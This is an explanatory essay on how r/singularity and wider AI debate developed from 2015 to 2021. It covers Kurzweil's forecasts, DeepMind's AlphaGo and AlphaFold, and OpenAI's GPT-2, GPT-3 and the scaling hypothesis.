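# r/singularity from 2015 to 2021: from Kurzweil's forecasts to deep learning

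## The forum in 2015 and the Kurzweil forecast behind it

r/singularity is a forum on the website Reddit about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and nobody can any longer foresee the course of events. Reddit consists of many such topic forums, called subreddits. Volunteer moderators run them, and members vote posts and comments up or down. r/singularity now has about four million members. In 2015 it was a small place that gained roughly 5,000 a year, and the dates most closely tied to its subject came from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

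According to a common account of the years up to 2021, the forum's members began as transhumanists, who want technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and death. In this account, they came to believe in the scaling hypothesis, which holds that making neural networks larger, with more data and computing power, is enough or nearly enough to reach general intelligence. Whether the account is right depends partly on what the forum was at the start and what Kurzweil had argued.

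### Origin, purpose and rules

The forum dates from 29 January 2008, according to Know Your Meme's *The Singularity*, an encyclopedia entry on internet culture written around 2012. Reddit first let users create their own subreddits that month, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Reddit*.

In the sidebar that Reddit displayed beside the posts in spring 2024, r/singularity's moderators committed the forum to "intelligent understanding" of the moment when AI passes human intelligence. They predicted superintelligence in the near future and added that "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity". They credited the mathematician John von Neumann with first using the term "Singularity" and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with popularizing it, and they gave two dates, Kurzweil's 2045 and Vinge's "before 2030". The four posting rules required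 members to stay on topic and be respectful, banned self-promotion and advertising, and encouraged discussion posts. None required members to define AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do) before predicting when it would arrive.

The sidebar probably defined the singularity in 2015 much as it did in 2024, though no dated copy from 2015 confirms this. Its opening line gives the forum's subject as the singularity and related topics such as AI and human enhancement, and Know Your Meme described the forum the same way around 2012. Several later sentences, including the one pairing Kurzweil's date with Vinge's, match an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* almost word for word. That copy seems to date from about 2011, the last year its history of the idea covers, and a moderator most likely copied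 the passage while that version was current. The line about deliberate action has no counterpart in the article's introduction, so its age is less certain. Moderators can also leave a sidebar unchanged for years. The sidebar of a neighbouring transhumanist forum still listed conferences from autumn 2018 long after they had ended.

The two dates in the sidebar come from rather different ideas of the singularity. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways this could happen: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said in a 1995 interview, preserved by Elon University, that he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely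 unknowable beyond that point". Kurzweil is much more willing to describe what comes after, when he expects people to have merged with their machines. According to Wikipedia's article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that Kurzweil extrapolates trends past the arrival of superhuman AI, which conflicts with Vinge's claim that such extrapolation is impossible.

Human enhancement was part of the forum's stated subject, and the sidebar lists biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces among the possible causes of a singularity. So posts on brain interfaces, life extension and mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) would have been on topic in 2015. Only the threads could show how much room members gave to each of these, or to a social question such as basic income, and the threads are hard to reach. In August 2025, as the programmer Willison (2025) noted,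 Reddit barred the Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages, from its posts, comments and profiles. Researchers still work from bulk copies of Reddit known as Pushshift dumps. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses them to study 38 million comments in 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024. Without a similar count for r/singularity, a surviving thread can show that some members held a view, but not how many did.

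### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil made his full case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The book starts from his earlier claim, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. His main evidence is the price of computation. He wrote in *Scientific American* that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year when he wrote the article.

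Kurzweil's forecast is very sensitive to the growth rate. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he recalled sharing an IBM 7094, which cost tens of millions of dollars, with other students at MIT. He said a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, which makes a billion times more computation per dollar, and he expected the same gain again within 25 years. A billion is about 2³⁰, so that gain would take thirty doublings, or one every ten months. In a talk that Fortune covered, he gave a rate of one doubling a year, which brings a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in ten years and about 34 million in 25. The 25-year gain is therefore about thirty times smaller if the doubling time is twelve months instead of ten.

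The forecast is much less sensitive to the estimate of a brain's computing power. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the book, puts it at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy around 2023 and one cent around 2037. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil used twice that figure. If computing power doubles every ten months, the higher figure delays the forecast by only ten months. Even an estimate a hundred times too low would delay it by only five or six years.

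Kurzweil called hardware of this power "necessary but not sufficient" for a machine to think. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) quotes the passage in its reconstruction of the book's argument. The software was to come from reverse engineering the brain, which meant working out its methods in enough detail to copy them. He again relied on exponential growth. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans were doubling in size about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data. He therefore expected both hardware and software to be ready by the end of the 2020s.

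This gives the 2029 date, but accounts differ slightly on what Kurzweil predicted would happen then. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him as saying that an AI would pass "a valid Turing test", in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. He equated passing with human-level intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he predicted an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". That is harder to achieve, since a machine might converse convincingly long before it could do everything else.

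For 2045 the book compares the world's new computers with the world's brains. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation as follows:

1. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each make 10²⁶ for the whole of humanity.
2. By 2030 the world spends about $10¹² a year on computation, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
3. In the early 2030s each lot buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so one year's new hardware adds at least 10²⁶, as much as all living people together.
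4. By the mid-2040s $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶, so one year's new hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human brains.

Kurzweil calls the last step the singularity and describes it as people multiplying their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. He makes the demanding assumption that the trend will speed up between the third and fourth steps. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes another thirty doublings in about fourteen years, so the doubling time has to fall from ten months to less than six.

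AI Impacts points out other gaps. It is unclear why the threshold should be a billion, or why machines equal to all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already transform the world. The calculation also counts the hardware produced in a year rather than the total in use, although that probably changes little. More importantly, Kurzweil shows that knowledge of the brain is growing fast but does not compare that growth, in years, with the growth of hardware, so nothing in his argument guarantees that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

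### Objections, replies and the record for 2019

Critics had two main complaints, both old by 2015. One was that exponential growth levels off. Wikipedia's article quotes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who argued in 2008 that a computer that designs faster computers would speed up progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can run, and "we'd just get there a bit faster".

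Kurzweil answers that single technologies level off and the trend continues with the next one. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) described plotting 49 computing machines from the past century on one graph. The growth continued through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such phase and expected three-dimensional chips to provide a sixth. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects progress to stop when transistors stop shrinking, but it doesn't really answer Hawkins, who was talking about limits on computers of any kind. Four successful transitions are also weak evidence that the next will come on schedule.

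The other complaint concerns software. The psychologist Steven Pinker said in 2008 that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems"; Know Your Meme reprints the remark along with the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod's phrase for the singularity, "rapture for nerds". Kurzweil's answer was to reverse engineer the brain, but this was the weakest part of his case. Sharper scans produce more data, but data can double every year while understanding improves slowly. AI Impacts considers the rate of progress in understanding the key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators, and thinks that settling it would take better measures of progress in neuroscience. Kurzweil's forecast and the scaling hypothesis both make cheap computation the driving force, but he expected the software to come from studying brains, while believers in scaling expect it to come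 from training larger networks. A member who moved from one view to the other would have had to give up less than the common account implies.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2019, and much of it did not happen. Phone calls did not routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and most roads had no automated driving systems. He put life expectancy above one hundred, but in the United States it was under 79. He was more accurate about privacy, predicting very strong encryption alongside databases that record nearly everyone's movements.

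One of Kurzweil's misses was in computing power, the part of the forecast that was supposed to be solid. He had expected a $4,000 computer (about $6,000 in 2019 money) to match the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second. An iMac Pro costing over $10,000 performed about 11 trillion, more than a thousand times fewer. Graphics chips, which run neural networks, came closer but also fell well short. At ten months per doubling, a thousandfold shortfall is a delay of about eight years.

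His overall accuracy is harder to measure. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that Kurzweil scored himself at 86 percent in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found the predictions difficult to score at all. Kurzweil's own score also came too early to cover his predictions for 2019. He did not change his dates, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, recorded after 2021, he still gave 2029 for the Turing test.

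Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would have put Kurzweil on a level with everyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

### How many members, and how optimistic

The forum had few members at the time. The Hive Index's *r/singularity*, a directory page that takes its numbers from the analytics tool GummySearch, lists about 5,000 new members a year from 2015 to 2017, then 8,000 in 2018, 17,000 in 2019, 33,000 in 2020 and 42,000 in 2021. The seven-year total is about 115,000, compared with 1.6 million new members in 2023 alone. The page has no figure for 2022, so it cannot show when the boom began.

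The later figures roughly match Reddit's own subscriber count. The yearly figures from 2013 to 2023, plus a third of the 1.8 million for 2024, add up to about 2.3 million, and Reddit listed 2,264,966 subscribers in spring 2024. This comparison can't test the early figures because they are too small to affect the total much.

Joining also takes one click, and a member who loses interest has little reason to leave. ARRG, a research team at the University of Alabama, compared subscribers with comments in Reddit's twenty most popular subreddits from 2012 to 2020. The two grew together in r/worldnews, but in r/todayilearned comments levelled off while subscribers kept arriving, and in r/videos comments eventually fell. ARRG adds that popular subreddits tend to gain subscribers because Reddit is growing. FlowingData's *Growth of Subreddits* (2018) found that 250 of about 110,000 subreddits accounted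 for half of all comments in September 2018. So r/singularity's eightfold rise in yearly joins between 2017 and 2021 is good evidence that more people were joining, but weaker evidence of more discussion. It is no evidence of what the newcomers believed, since sceptics and curious people join too.

*Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017), a study of opinion about AI, did not cover r/singularity. It analysed some 200,000 tweets about AI from February 2017 and concluded in an appendix that Reddit users were more optimistic than Twitter users. The Reddit sample was 21,420 posts by 5,382 users on r/artificial, r/machinelearning and r/datascience, mostly from the winter of 2016 to 2017. The largest topic, at 23 percent of posts, was careers in data science. The study measured optimism with software that counts emotional words, so a post thanking someone for a great tutorial would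 score as positive whatever its author thought about the future of AI.

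## AlphaGo and later DeepMind results, 2016 to 2021

Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come from studying the brain. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, instead used neural networks trained on recorded games and then on games against itself. Its developer, DeepMind, was a Google-owned company in London that had set out in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. AlphaGo's win over a Go champion in March 2016 and the results that followed gave people interested in the singularity newer material to debate than Kurzweil's graphs.

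### How AlphaGo won

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are simple, but there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, according to a DeepMind paper quoted by Gizmodo, and no program can search more than a tiny fraction of them. A chess program can look a few moves ahead and then judge the position by rules of thumb, such as counting pieces, but nobody had found rules that worked as well for Go. Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that computers had previously played Go only as well as amateurs. Experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years.

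AlphaGo cut the search down with two neural networks. The policy network proposed moves, so the program could ignore most of the legal ones. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to search to the end of the game. DeepMind trained them in three stages:

1. The policy network learned from 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time. The previous record was 44 percent.
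2. Versions of this network played each other, which is called self-play. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, moves from won games became more likely and moves from lost games less likely.
3. The self-play games supplied positions with known winners, and the value network learned from those.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks using Monte Carlo tree search. It tried many continuations, favouring moves that had gone well in earlier tries and moves that the policy network rated highly. It scored the positions it reached with the value network and with quick simulated games, then played the move that had done best. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

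AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won all but one of 500 games against the other top Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 behind closed doors. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional, but Fan was much weaker than the world's best players. Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 world titles, agreed to play next and said he was confident of winning.

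AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Google admitted that the result surprised its own team. According to AlphaGo's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing its move 37 in the second game. The DeepMind researcher Marc Lanctot recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that people wrote articles about the move and printed it on T-shirts. Lee won the fourth game with his move 78, which was just as improbable by the same measure.

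The fourth game also exposed a weakness. Alex Irpan, who was doing AI research at the time and posted notes after every game, described how AlphaGo lost a strong lead by answering move 78 badly and then played a series of moves that looked awful even to him, a near-beginner. The explanation he trusted most was that the search had missed Lee's move and that the bad moves afterward followed from the program's objective, which was to maximize its chance of winning regardless of the margin. AlphaGo gave away points to make a win safer when it was ahead, which commentators on the second game had mistaken for errors. When it was behind, it chose moves that would work only if the opponent blundered, even if no strong player would make that mistake.

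Irpan had seen the same thing in his own tic-tac-toe program. When it faced two threats and could block only one, it blocked neither and started a line elsewhere, which could help only if the opponent failed to finish the game. He doubted that anyone could confirm the explanation for AlphaGo, because each of its moves depended on millions of calculations inside a network that was hard to interpret.

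### Learning without human games

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Five months later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program had one network instead of two, took only the stones on the board as input, and did without the quick simulated games that earlier versions used.

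The network began by playing at random. Looking ahead with tree search produced better moves than the network could find alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeated over millions of games. No human had to grade the play because the rules of Go determine the winner, but few problems outside games can be scored so easily and reliably.

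After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it was stronger than the version that had defeated Ke. Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the joseki, standard sequences that players had refined over many generations, and dropped some of them for sequences of its own. Human players also learned from AlphaGo. In DeepMind's *2017* (2017), a review of the year, Ke, who had just won 20 games in a row, credited his match against AlphaGo with making him rethink the game.

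Silver, who led the project, told the news agency AFP that AlphaGo Zero showed "algorithms matter much more" than the big data and massive computation that people assume machine learning depends on. The remark, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, is in tension with the scaling hypothesis. The hardware seemed to support his view. Scientific American reported that the version that beat Lee needed 48 of Google's specialized chips and AlphaGo Zero only four.

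That comparison is misleading because AlphaGo Zero needed only four chips to play a match, but far more to generate its millions of training games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that enthusiasts who want to build their own version find the algorithms manageable but the computing power hard to get. Silver was right that a better algorithm had made human games unnecessary, but the algorithm still needed a great deal of computation. Someone who followed DeepMind closely in 2017 could become much more optimistic about AI and still have little reason to think that larger networks alone would be enough.

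### What a Go program says about general intelligence

News coverage was divided. Gizmodo described AlphaGo Zero as the "technological singularity inching ever closer". In Scientific American, Littman (2016) called the win over Lee a relatively narrow achievement in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*. The same magazine introduced *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* as the story of a "decisive step" towards overtaking natural intelligence. Google wrote that it was still a long way from AGI.

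*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) explains why AlphaGo prompted this argument more than Deep Blue had. Deep Blue won by brute force, which left people wondering whether chess required intelligence. AlphaGo learned, so it seemed more general and harder to control, and people began asking about jobs, creativity and general intelligence. Some of the coverage was wrong, including an article cited in the paper that described AlphaGo Zero as "smart and self-aware".

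The more careful arguments took place outside r/singularity, on Facebook, personal blogs and LessWrong, a discussion site whose users had a strong interest in AI risk. Members of the subreddit may have read these arguments, but they are not evidence of what members thought.

After the Fan Hui result, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo's win, unlike Deep Blue's, was a sign that little time remained before advanced AI. In a LessWrong thread, *AlphaGo*, one commenter objected that people could have said the same when programs mastered checkers or chess. Another answered that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so methods that could handle both vision and Go might soon handle the rest. The first replied that a laptop runs spreadsheets and video games on the same circuits, but the software can still differ enormously.

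The sceptics in the thread also pointed out that in Go both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and every game ends with a clear result. Outside the game, people often have to learn from a single example or in changing conditions. One commenter asked how useful data from the 1950s would be for modelling today's American economy.

Another exchange concerned how much practice AlphaGo had needed. AlphaGo trained on 160,000 human games, containing 29 million positions. A commenter estimated that a professional might know as many as 100,000 games, or up to 20 million positions. That would take about 27 games a day for ten years, and others thought the estimate too high. The comparison also leaves out the more than one million games AlphaGo played against itself, for which the professional has no equivalent. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that AlphaGo learned as efficiently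 as people do.

After the second game of the Lee match, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that truly superhuman play might look like an even game to human observers until the machine won. He later added a note that the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this.

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a better case. He had argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argued that the new program counted against Hanson in several ways. It was simple, and it surpassed human players within days without using any of their accumulated knowledge. One laboratory was also well ahead of the others. On Hanson's view that should be difficult, because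 progress in any field requires many components that different companies develop and sell to one another. Yudkowsky allowed that DeepMind's lead might come from Google's chips, from expertise that others lacked, or from both. He also stressed the speed of the improvement, since only two years separated the first win over a professional from a program that could beat the version that had defeated the champion 100–0.

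Hanson responded, as the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s November 2017 Newsletter* (2017) noted. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool, but argued that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Useful software usually combines many of them with a lot of messy detail. Foom would require one system to outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and average progress across those tasks had been slow. He therefore thought one more tool was very weak evidence of whether a few would eventually be enough. He thought the best evidence would be how complex broadly capable systems turn out to be, and the human brain, arguably the only one available, looked complex to him.

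Hanson is more convincing about breadth, because a program that can only play Go can't show how many other abilities would follow. Yudkowsky's argument about speed is reasonable, at least where a computer can generate its own practice and score it perfectly. Neither argument establishes how much of the economy resembles Go in that respect, and Hanson conceded that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

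After the first game, Irpan read comments that predicted a 5–0 result and treated Stephen Hawking's fears about AI as confirmed. He objected that one game was no basis for expecting AGI within a few years. But he also thought that researchers play down progress so habitually that they can miss how important a result is, and he called this one a watershed whatever the final score.

Irpan also gave a timeline for AGI, though he didn't define the term. He was 75 percent confident that AGI would arrive in 20 to 40 years (2036 to 2056). After discussing it on Facebook, he changed this to 50 percent confidence in 30 to 55 years (2046 to 2071). Irpan admired AlphaGo and took AI risk seriously enough to donate to MIRI, but even his earliest date was seven years after Kurzweil's 2029.

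### From games to proteins

DeepMind's next programs addressed some of the objections that Go was too narrow a test. AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go, and overtook the leading chess program after four hours of training. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a video game that hides much of the map, and by late 2019 it ranked above 99.8 percent of active players, though like the original AlphaGo it first had to learn from human games. MuZero, also from 2019, mastered 57 Atari video games and the three board games without being given the rules, by learning to predict what mattered for choosing its moves. Although the same method could work for many games, each game still needed its own trained program.

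When they announced AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis named protein folding as a problem that similar techniques might solve. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs work by attaching to proteins, so knowing their shapes is valuable in medicine. In results announced on 30 November 2020, AlphaFold 2 outperformed around 100 other teams in CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes that is held every two years. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* quoted John Moult, a co-founder of the contest, as saying that "in some sense the problem is solved".

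Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, presented AlphaFold 2 as the work of a company best known for playing games. AlphaGo Zero had learned by playing against itself, but protein shapes can't be learned that way, and AlphaFold 2 trained on structures that biologists had spent decades working out in laboratories. It was good evidence that neural networks could do important science, but it gave little reason to expect self-play to work outside games.

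Biologists could check AlphaFold 2's predictions against experiments, which made its success easier to judge than some of AlphaGo's moves. At the press conference after AlphaGo's defeat, a journalist had asked what would happen if a medical system made a recommendation that looked wrong and doctors trusted it anyway. Hassabis replied that AlphaGo was a prototype and that healthcare would require stringent testing. Much of the work of medicine remained even with AlphaFold 2's accurate structures, since a protein's structure does not by itself provide a safe drug. AlphaFold 2 also predicted a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, so it was generous to call the problem "solved". A blog post titled *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (2020) appeared two days after the announcement.

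AlphaFold 2 was more relevant than any game-playing system to the older transhumanist hopes of curing disease and slowing ageing. It got an enthusiastic welcome on the Extropy list, a transhumanist mailing list separate from r/singularity. Ford (2020), who organized transhumanist events in Australia, called the news extremely exciting in *‘The game has changed.’ AI triumphs at solving protein structures*. He asked whether it was fair to say protein folding had been solved, but did not mention longer lives.

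## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the argument that scale is enough

DeepMind trained a separate program for almost every problem it took on. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both were language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, and they could attempt many tasks without separate training for each. GPT-3 was largely an enlarged GPT-2, and its abilities persuaded some observers that enlarging networks further might be enough to reach general intelligence. Threads about the two models on r/singularity are hard to find, so the evidence of how people reacted comes from researchers, bloggers and other parts of Reddit.

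### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Reddit's voters had unknowingly helped select its training text, eight million web pages that OpenAI found by following links from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. OpenAI took that score as a rough sign that people had found the page worthwhile.

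GPT-2 could continue a few opening words with text that stayed coherent for up to a page. About half its attempts were reasonable on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes made basic mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. It could also translate, summarize and answer questions to some extent, although nobody had trained it for those tasks.

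OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and flood social media with abuse and spam. It released the smallest version at once and the larger ones over nine months:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so the "345M" and "355M" models are the same one.

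Many language researchers disliked the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The Next Web quoted a researcher who knew of no colleague who had seen the large model, although journalists had. That made it more plausible that OpenAI was seeking publicity, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's fear was insincere. OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

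Nine months later there was little sign of the feared misuse. OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), found people discussing misuse on public forums but hardly anyone able to carry it out. The monitoring could not rule out secret use by governments or criminal groups. Delaying the release had limited value, because students at Brown University had published a similar model by August.

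Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model was about twice the size of the 774-million-parameter one but scored only 0.19 points higher, and OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason to release it.

### Bots that imitated subreddits

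By June 2019 Reddit users could read GPT-2's output in r/SubSimulatorGPT2, where bots wrote all the posts and comments except an introduction. Its creator asked people not to post there and gave them a companion subreddit for discussion. Solaiman and colleagues cited a news story about the bots as an example of literary art made with GPT-2.

The creator collected up to about 500,000 comments from each subreddit and fine-tuned a copy of the 345-million-parameter model on them, training it further on this narrower set of text. Labels marked where each comment began and ended and which comment it answered. To make a thread, the program had one bot generate a post, then gave the post to other bots to generate comments, and gave them those comments to generate replies. The bots in a thread sometimes all imitated the same subreddit and sometimes each imitated a different one.

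An older subreddit, r/SubredditSimulator, had used Markov chains, which choose each word from only the few words before it. GPT-2's threads were much more coherent, though they tended to deteriorate as they grew longer. In January 2020 the creator of the GPT-2 subreddit switched to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but also replaced the separate bots with one model trained on text from all the subreddits together. Readers therefore could not tell how much of any improvement came from the extra parameters.

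### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind.

The title refers to learning from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model to continue. To get a translation, a user could write ten English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then an eleventh English word. The most likely continuation is the French for that word. The model's parameters don't change, so it has to infer the task from the prompt and retains nothing for the next user. OpenAI tested GPT-3 with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, with one example, and with only an instruction. Larger models made much better use of the examples, though GPT-3 still struggled with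 some tasks.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer who had experimented with GPT-2, recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the GPT-3 paper met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". A follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), describes the prevailing view as disappointment that OpenAI had built a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, with much the same design, and had gained only moderately higher scores on standard tests.

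The mood changed that summer, when OpenAI let some users try GPT-3. They found that it could write jokes, poems and mostly working code, which was hard to predict from its test scores. Within about half a year the paper had won a best-paper award. Branwen was arguing for scaling and may exaggerate how cold the first reception was. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), called the paper "seminal". By February 2021 a blogger was writing in *9 months since GPT-3 revolution* (2021) that "True AI" could emerge at any moment.

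### The power law

OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger model would do better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported how a language model's loss changes with its size. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

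After training models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076, with N꜀ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary. The formula holds when the model has enough data and training. It gives a loss of about 2.30 for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and about 1.60 for GPT-3's 175 billion, a reduction of roughly 30 percent, since (175/1.5)^−0.076 ≈ 0.70. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rises from about 10 percent to 20 percent.

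These gains are predictable but require much larger models. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5 percent, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The largest model used to derive the formula was the size of GPT-2, so GPT-3 tested whether the trend would continue. As Branwen pointed out, the trend did continue, although many people had expected the gains to level off by then.

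Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to end, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They calculated that their own formulas would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Beyond that point, the formula for computation predicts a lower loss than the amount of training text would allow. They described the limit as many orders of magnitude away, and said their estimate could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the estimated limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local fits and adds a constant for the loss that no amount of scaling removes.

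### Branwen's scaling hypothesis

Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis adds a theory of intelligence to the power law for loss. Under this hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

Branwen argues that a model improves by learning first which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words occur together, then grammar. The remaining mistakes are rarer and harder to fix. Any reader would notice if a model called a woman named Janelle "he", but learning to get such pronouns right lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Other mistakes are about whether a character is still alive, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Branwen concludes that the last small reductions in loss require the most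 intelligence, because only something like common sense and reasoning can achieve them.

Branwen argues that large and varied data pushes a large network towards general methods. He accepts that networks memorize answers when they can, because storing a few sums is easier than learning to add. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, and eventually a general rule for addition takes less room than the list.

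Branwen attributes a weaker version of the hypothesis to DeepMind, in which researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind before scaling it up. Lack of computing power would not explain DeepMind's caution, since GPT-3's training took only about twice the estimated computation of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games.

Branwen had long found the argument about prediction unconvincing and lists several ways it could fail. Learning to reason might require more text than exists. A network could keep absorbing facts without ever reaching the harder skills, or its design might limit it however large it became. GPT-3 reduced these worries for Branwen but did not remove them. Branwen answers "I don't know" in the essay's question-and-answer passage when asked what a further 30 percent reduction in loss would bring.

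Reddit also had a separate forum for discussing such work, r/mlscaling. The *ML Scaling Subreddit* page describes it as a place for research on models with billions of parameters, and compares that research to high-energy physics because of the investment required. Growing interest in scaling may therefore not have shown up on r/singularity.

### From lower loss to general intelligence

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful language tasks. They noted that smooth improvement can conceal sudden changes in ability. This helps Branwen's case, but it also means that no one can predict from the curve which abilities will appear or when. Because the loss is an average over all text, a model can lower it by learning more names and dates, while the rare passages that demand reasoning hardly affect it. Branwen's observation about the last fractions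 of loss is therefore also a reason to distrust loss as a measure of intelligence, at least until it gets very low.

In an archived Reddit exchange, commenters discussed a possible successor to GPT-3 that would be 100 to 1,000 times larger. The copy does not identify the subreddit, so the exchange is not evidence of opinion on r/singularity. One commenter expected that even a model 100,000 times larger would be a perfect conversation machine with no desires or stable identity. Another replied that predicting text with superhuman accuracy might cause a network to develop goals and memory. This second commenter saw a small but real chance of AGI within a few years, but did not define the term.

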